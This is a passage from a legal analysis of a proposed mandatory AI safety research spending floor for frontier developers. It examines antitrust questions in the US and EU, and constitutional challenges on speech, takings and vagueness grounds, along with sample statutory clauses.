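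Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own call for coordinated pacing and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. The federal agencies responded to his request, not to the legislators' letter. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver to do so.

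The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said the department was considering new guidance. But Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that no company had yet asked for a meeting. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October companies had asked both Congress and the regulators for a broad exemption.

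New antitrust guidance would probably follow a 2014 statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement would help with reports of model vulnerabilities but does not settle whether rivals can coordinate their development pace or training investment. Agreeing on a common research share is much closer to that kind of coordination than to sharing vulnerability reports.

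The agencies issued more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) calls the withdrawal a costly error and asks for new safe harbours. The old guidelines would not have helped much here, because their safe harbour for research normally required at least three comparable research efforts outside the collaboration, and a pact meant to cover every frontier developer would leave none. A newer proposal, reported by aicentral in *The “Safety” Cartel*, would protect research partners with up to 25% of the market, a share the leading developers together would almost certainly exceed.

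Developers can instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on a particular contract. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, but several thought such guidance would be useful. In a favourable letter, the department states only that it does not currently intend to sue. A court may find the letter persuasive, but a state or private plaintiff can still sue.

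On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports their argument that a slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies heavily on executives' public support for Amodei's proposal. That support is weak evidence of an actual agreement, but a signed contract would be direct evidence.

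The subscribers would still have to prove they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent ruling against consumers who claimed that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. Their claim failed because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. Subscribers challenging a research-share contract would need to show that Developer A would have used the $1.2bn to give them a better model. Even so, they could probably get into court more easily than a citizen trying to enforce a floor, because they can claim to have lost money.

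### The European exemption

EU competition law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The companies must prove that it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place.

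In *CECED* (1999), the Commission exempted a comparable agreement, in which washing-machine makers with more than 90% of European sales agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It did so because buyers would save on electricity and society would benefit from less pollution. Developers could make a similar case for safety research, but its benefits are much harder to measure than savings on electricity.

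The third condition is the hardest to meet, because the Commission would ask why developers need a common 10% when they could share safety findings or fund a joint laboratory. Developers could answer that no company will move $1.2bn out of capability research unless its rivals do the same, and they would need evidence of this from their own budgets. The fourth condition looks easier, since developers would still compete on price, capability and release dates. But the EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, so the Commission may want proof that the contract does not weaken competition.

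The 10% must also remain a minimum. In 2021, the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. If developers treated 10% as a maximum, their contract would look much more like the carmakers' agreement than the washing-machine makers'.

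## Defending the floor against speech, property and fair-notice claims

Even if Congress has the power to impose a floor, Developer A can argue that its $1.2bn duty violates constitutional rights. It would probably claim that the floor interferes with free speech and takes property without compensation, and that "safety research" is too vague a term to base penalties on. These claims challenge the duty itself, whichever legal route Congress uses, while the jury and excessive-fines objections concern only the penalty.

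No court has ruled on a research floor. xAI has made speech, property and fair-notice claims against a milder California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges who heard the appeal on 18 November seemed sceptical of its case.

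### Whether research is speech

Researchers write code, exchange ideas and publish results, and courts have protected some of this as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician needed an export licence to post an encryption program online. A Ninth Circuit panel held that source code is expressive because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not a precedent. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, but added that courts must also consider what the code does when it runs.

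Model weights are further from speech than source code because they are long lists of numbers that people don't read to learn ideas. Judges have also been reluctant to treat every automated output as expression. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* reports that the companies have since challenged a related law, AB 1709, with largely the same arguments.

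Developer A would do better to rely on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling prescription records for use in marketing drugs. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 because the law singled out particular speakers and content. The Court also said that creating and sharing information is speech. A floor has some of the same features, since it defines qualifying research by subject and applies only to frontier developers.

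The company could also cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), which struck down a tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The tax exempted the first $100,000 of purchases a year, so only a handful of large papers paid it. A floor that starts at $1bn of research spending also applies to only a few large companies. The government could answer that frontier developers are not the press, and that the threshold is based on risk.

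*Sorrell* also supports the government, because the Court said that the First Amendment does not prevent rules on commerce or conduct from incidentally burdening speech. Under a floor, Developer A could still spend the other 90% of its budget studying whatever it liked, and could publicly argue that safety research is a waste of money. For decades, federal law has also required pesticide and drug companies to conduct safety studies.

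If a court found that the floor burdens speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the floor serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it and upheld the law unanimously under this test. Preventing an AI catastrophe is plainly an important interest. The government would have more trouble explaining why a 5% floor would not be enough.

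The speech claim against a duty to do research in-house is therefore fairly weak. It would become much stronger if the statute told Developer A what to conclude or made it publish its findings. The drafter can rule this out:

> Nothing in this Act requires a developer to publish research findings, to reach a particular conclusion, or to express agreement with any view about AI risk.

A broader clause in Oldham's California initiative described the initiative's rules as regulating AI systems as commercial products and services. It also required courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, to any commission order that restricts protected expression because of its content. A drafter should leave out this requirement because it gives up the argument for a less demanding test.

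California has done worse in court with laws aimed directly at what people say. In August 2025, a federal judge in Sacramento struck down two of its laws on AI-generated election deepfakes. The judge ruled that one, which made campaign-related deepfakes unlawful, violated the First Amendment. The other, AB 2655, was struck down because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects online platforms, although the plaintiffs had also argued that it would chill political speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*.

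### When a licence becomes a prior restraint

If the floor is a licence condition, Developer A could call the licence a prior restraint on speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly if they wanted to ban a film, and prove that the ban was justified. The *Bernstein* panel objected that the encryption rules set no firm deadline and let officials refuse a licence almost at will.

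The strength of the prior-restraint objection depends on what needs a licence. A licence to start a training run is unlikely to count as a prior restraint, because training is computation. Selling access to a finished model looks more like selling a product, though the company would reply that the model produces text. A licence to publish source code or model weights is close to the one in *Bernstein*, and a licence to publish a research paper would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

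The reason for refusing the licence also matters. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The closure stopped the shop from selling books, but the state was punishing conduct unrelated to them. The sample licensing clause likewise lets an official suspend new models because of a shortfall in the accounts, regardless of what those models would output. To keep the suspension within *Arcara*, the statute should exempt papers and source code, set a deadline for each decision, and let the developer go straight to court.

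### Publishing the safety share

A law that makes Developer A announce that it spends 4% on safety does compel speech, so a court will have to choose a test. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
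- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The easiest test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), about a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases without saying that losing clients might owe costs. The government can require facts that are uncontroversial and reasonably related to its interest, if the burden is not undue.

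Courts used to apply their most lenient First Amendment test to most factual disclosure laws. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that test to notices California required in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that California could require a company to disclose its existing policies, but not its position on contested categories the state had chosen.

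Bernal considered *Zauderer* for AB 2013 but applied *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements. He treated training data as commercial information because it could help customers choose between models. He still gave xAI "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" once there is more evidence about how useful the summaries are. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning.

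The closest ruling on requiring developers to publish their safety share concerns greenhouse gases. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel considered two California climate laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court declined to block a duty to report emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, because these figures were factual and investors could use them to judge risk. The court found that requiring companies to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers (Scope 3), or to describe how climate change threatens their business, probably violates the First Amendment. The decision is preliminary, and the case will continue.

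| What Developer A would have to publish | Closest part of *Sanchez* | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| $20bn of research, $0.8bn of it qualifying, a share of 4% | A company's own emissions | Survives |
| Safety research by its suppliers and customers | Scope 3 emissions | Fails |
| Whether 4% is enough to prevent a catastrophe | Climate risk reports | Fails |

Developer A would object that the 4% figure is less factual than a measurement of carbon dioxide in tonnes, because it depends on the government's view of what makes AI safe. Legislators can address this objection by labelling the figure "qualifying research under section 5" in the statute and letting the company publish its own figure beside it.

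The legislature also needs evidence that disclosure does some good. According to WilmerHale, the *Sanchez* court credited studies showing that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Nobody has studied the effect of mandatory reporting on safety research. India's comply-or-explain rule is some evidence that publicity can raise spending, but it also set a 2% target. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that California's further argument, that companies mislead the public about their climate record, failed because the state had not shown that they do so routinely. By that standard, OpenAI's 20% pledge would be only one example. A stronger record would show that investors and large customers want the figure and cannot get it.

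In a second helpful decision, *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain price increases and report costs, including spending on continuing safety research for the drug. Atkins reports that the judges at xAI's hearing mentioned recent rulings on climate and drug-price disclosure. The claim against publishing the bare totals is therefore weak in the Ninth Circuit, where many developers would sue, though another circuit or the Supreme Court could disagree.

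### Paying into a common research fund

If the statute makes Developer A pay its $1.2bn into a fund that others spend, the company might be paying for speech it disagrees with, such as a report that its models are dangerous. The Supreme Court has developed its rules on such payments mostly in cases about food advertising.

| Case | Who had to pay for what | Result and reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers* (1997) | Californian fruit growers, for joint advertising | Upheld, because the payments were part of a wider scheme that already regulated how growers sold fruit |
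| *United States v. United Foods* (2001) | Mushroom producers, for joint advertising | Struck down, because there was no wider scheme and advertising was the main purpose |
| *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) | Cattle producers, $1 a head for beef promotion | Upheld, because the government controlled the message |

A fund created by a comprehensive AI safety law would look more like *Glickman*, while a fund set up on its own would look more like *United Foods*. The government could also argue that the fund mainly buys experiments, which are not speech. But researchers will want to publish the results, and a court might not separate the experiments from the publications.

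*Johanns* offers the surest defence, but to rely on it the government would have to control what the fund says, and researchers would reasonably object to officials approving their conclusions. The drafter can avoid this by sending the payment to the Treasury and having Congress appropriate money for research grants, because taxpayers generally cannot use the First Amendment to object to how the government spends their money. Without this step, a First Amendment claim against an independent fund is moderately strong.

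### Whether a duty to spend is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Developer A would say that the floor takes $1.2bn from its shareholders for the public's benefit. Its best precedent is *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). A 1992 law made Eastern, which had left coal mining in 1965, pay an estimated $50m to $100m for the health care of its former miners and their families. The Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the law as applied to Eastern.

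Four justices called the law a taking. Justice Anthony Kennedy supplied the fifth vote against it on a different ground, that Congress had violated due process by penalizing conduct from decades earlier. He agreed with the four dissenters that an ordinary duty to pay money is not a taking, because it does not involve any particular piece of property. Five justices therefore rejected the takings claim, and lower courts have generally followed their view.

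A floor leaves Developer A better off than a company that has to pay someone else, because it keeps its money until it buys research and then owns the research. Meeting the duty by reallocating money costs it $480m a year on the earlier assumption, or 4% of its $12bn profit. Courts have upheld heavier burdens. In *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed Congress to make employers that left a shared pension plan pay their share of its unfunded benefits.

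The statute still needs to address Kennedy's concern about retroactive liability. If Congress passed a 10% floor and ordered Developer A to make up the same shortfall for each of the five previous years, the company would owe $6bn for conduct that was lawful at the time. The statute should count only spending after it takes effect, with perhaps a year's notice so that the company can finish planned research.

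A different test applies when the government demands money in return for a permit. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), officials told a Florida landowner who wanted to build on wetlands that he could either shrink the project or pay for improvements to public land miles away. The Court held that a demand for money in exchange for a land-use permit must have an "essential nexus" to the harm the project would cause and be roughly proportional to it. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), about a $23,420 traffic fee for building a home, the Court held unanimously that permit conditions set by a legislature are not exempt from this test. It left open whether a fee on a whole class of property must be tailored as closely as a demand made of one owner.

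A licence that requires Developer A to pay $1.2bn into a research fund resembles these demands. If a court treated it as one, the government would have to show that the sum roughly matches the harm from the company's models. If officials put the chance of a $1tn disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected annual harm would be $1bn, which is close enough, but nobody could verify the estimate. The government would probably still win, because *Koontz* rested on the link between the payment and a specific parcel of land, and courts have been slow to extend it. A general duty would avoid the risk of losing on this ground.

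The duty to spend should therefore apply to every covered developer under the statute itself, whether or not the developer seeks a permit or licence. The government can then suspend a licence as a penalty for breaking the duty, rather than making the company buy the licence by funding research. Drafters should also hesitate before copying the property safeguards in Oldham's initiative, which would have reduced a company's obligations if the projected harm did not occur. Applied to safety research, that rule would reduce the duty whenever the research succeeded in preventing harm.

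Orders that target particular assets are legally riskier than orders to spend money. If Congress made Developer A give outside researchers time on its chips, the company could cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Court held that requiring farms to admit union organizers was a taking. Forced disclosure of trade secrets raises a similar problem, but the report of totals mostly avoids it. xAI based its property claim on trade secrets, according to Sokhansanj (2026) in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, and Developer A would find it hard to argue that one percentage is a trade secret.

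### Whether "safety research" is too vague to punish

Due process requires a law to be clear enough for people to know what they must do, and to limit how arbitrarily officials can enforce it. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out findings against television networks over brief swearing and nudity because the regulator had tightened its policy only after the broadcasts. A statute that fined developers for spending too little on "AI safety" without defining the term would risk the same result, since one official could count an interpretability project that another rejected the next year.

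The draft definition in this reference is harder to attack as vague. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court explained that economic rules need less precision because businesses can read the law before they act and ask the regulator what it means. The Court is also more lenient when penalties are civil and apply only to people who knew what they were doing. But it is stricter when a law threatens speech, so Developer A's vagueness claim is stronger if it persuades the judge that research is expression.

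xAI argued that AB 2013, an AI statute, does not define "dataset" and that its list of required information is incomplete. Bernal answered in his ruling that the company used the word easily in its own complaint, and that a list can guide developers without covering everything. He left open whether more evidence might change the result.

The hard part of the floor is "primary purpose", on which honest people can disagree. Advance rulings and safe harbours (published examples that automatically count) give the company a way to find out before it spends the money:

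> (a) If a developer describes a planned project and the Under Secretary does not answer within 90 days, the project is qualifying research for that fiscal year.
>
> (b) Work that matches a published example is qualifying research. A change to the examples applies only from the next fiscal year.
>
> (c) No penalty applies to spending that the developer disclosed in its return and counted under a reasonable reading of this Act.

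If Developer A asks whether its $120m of experiments on weapons requests count toward the floor and gets approval, a later official could not fine it for counting them. If it counted $200m of other work without asking, and a court later rejected that work, it would have to make up the $200m but would pay no fine as long as its reading of the rule was reasonable. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit likewise accepted the agency's reading of a toxic waste rule but cancelled the fine, because the company could not have worked out that reading in advance.

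Oldham's text contains a similar system of optional safe harbours, and lets courts decide for themselves whether the commission has given fair notice of which AI systems are covered. Protections like these make the vagueness claim weak in clear cases, and in doubtful ones the claim would mostly reduce penalties. Vagueness is probably Developer A's best claim against an in-house duty if the law lacks such protections.

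### Three versions of Developer A's duty

| Version | Speech | Property | Fair notice | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the 4% share | Certain to face scrutiny, but recent rulings favour factual totals | Low | Low, if only knowingly false figures bring penalties | Lowest |
| Spend another $1.2bn in-house | Low, if the law requires no findings or opinions | Low | Moderate without advance rulings | Middle |
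| Pay $1.2bn into a research fund | Moderate, unless the money goes through the Treasury | Low as a general charge, higher as the price of a licence | Moderate, because the shortfall depends on the definition | Highest |

The first two options are close. The *Sanchez* ruling supports publication, while no court has considered an in-house duty, and a judge who disliked the idea would have more room to block it. Publication also leaves Developer A free to stay at 4%. A legislature that wants the research could combine publication with an in-house duty and use the fund only for companies that fail to make up a shortfall.

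If a law combines a duty to spend with a duty to publish, a court that strikes down one may also strike down the other. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit found that California probably cannot require Scope 3 reports and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the rest of the law can stand without them. If it can't, California could lose the emissions reports that the judges had allowed. Oldham's initiative guarded against this by naming the core provisions that should survive if others were struck down. A law that sets a floor can do the same in one sentence: "The duty to spend in section 3 and the duty to publish in section 4 are separate, and each remains in force if a court invalidates the other."
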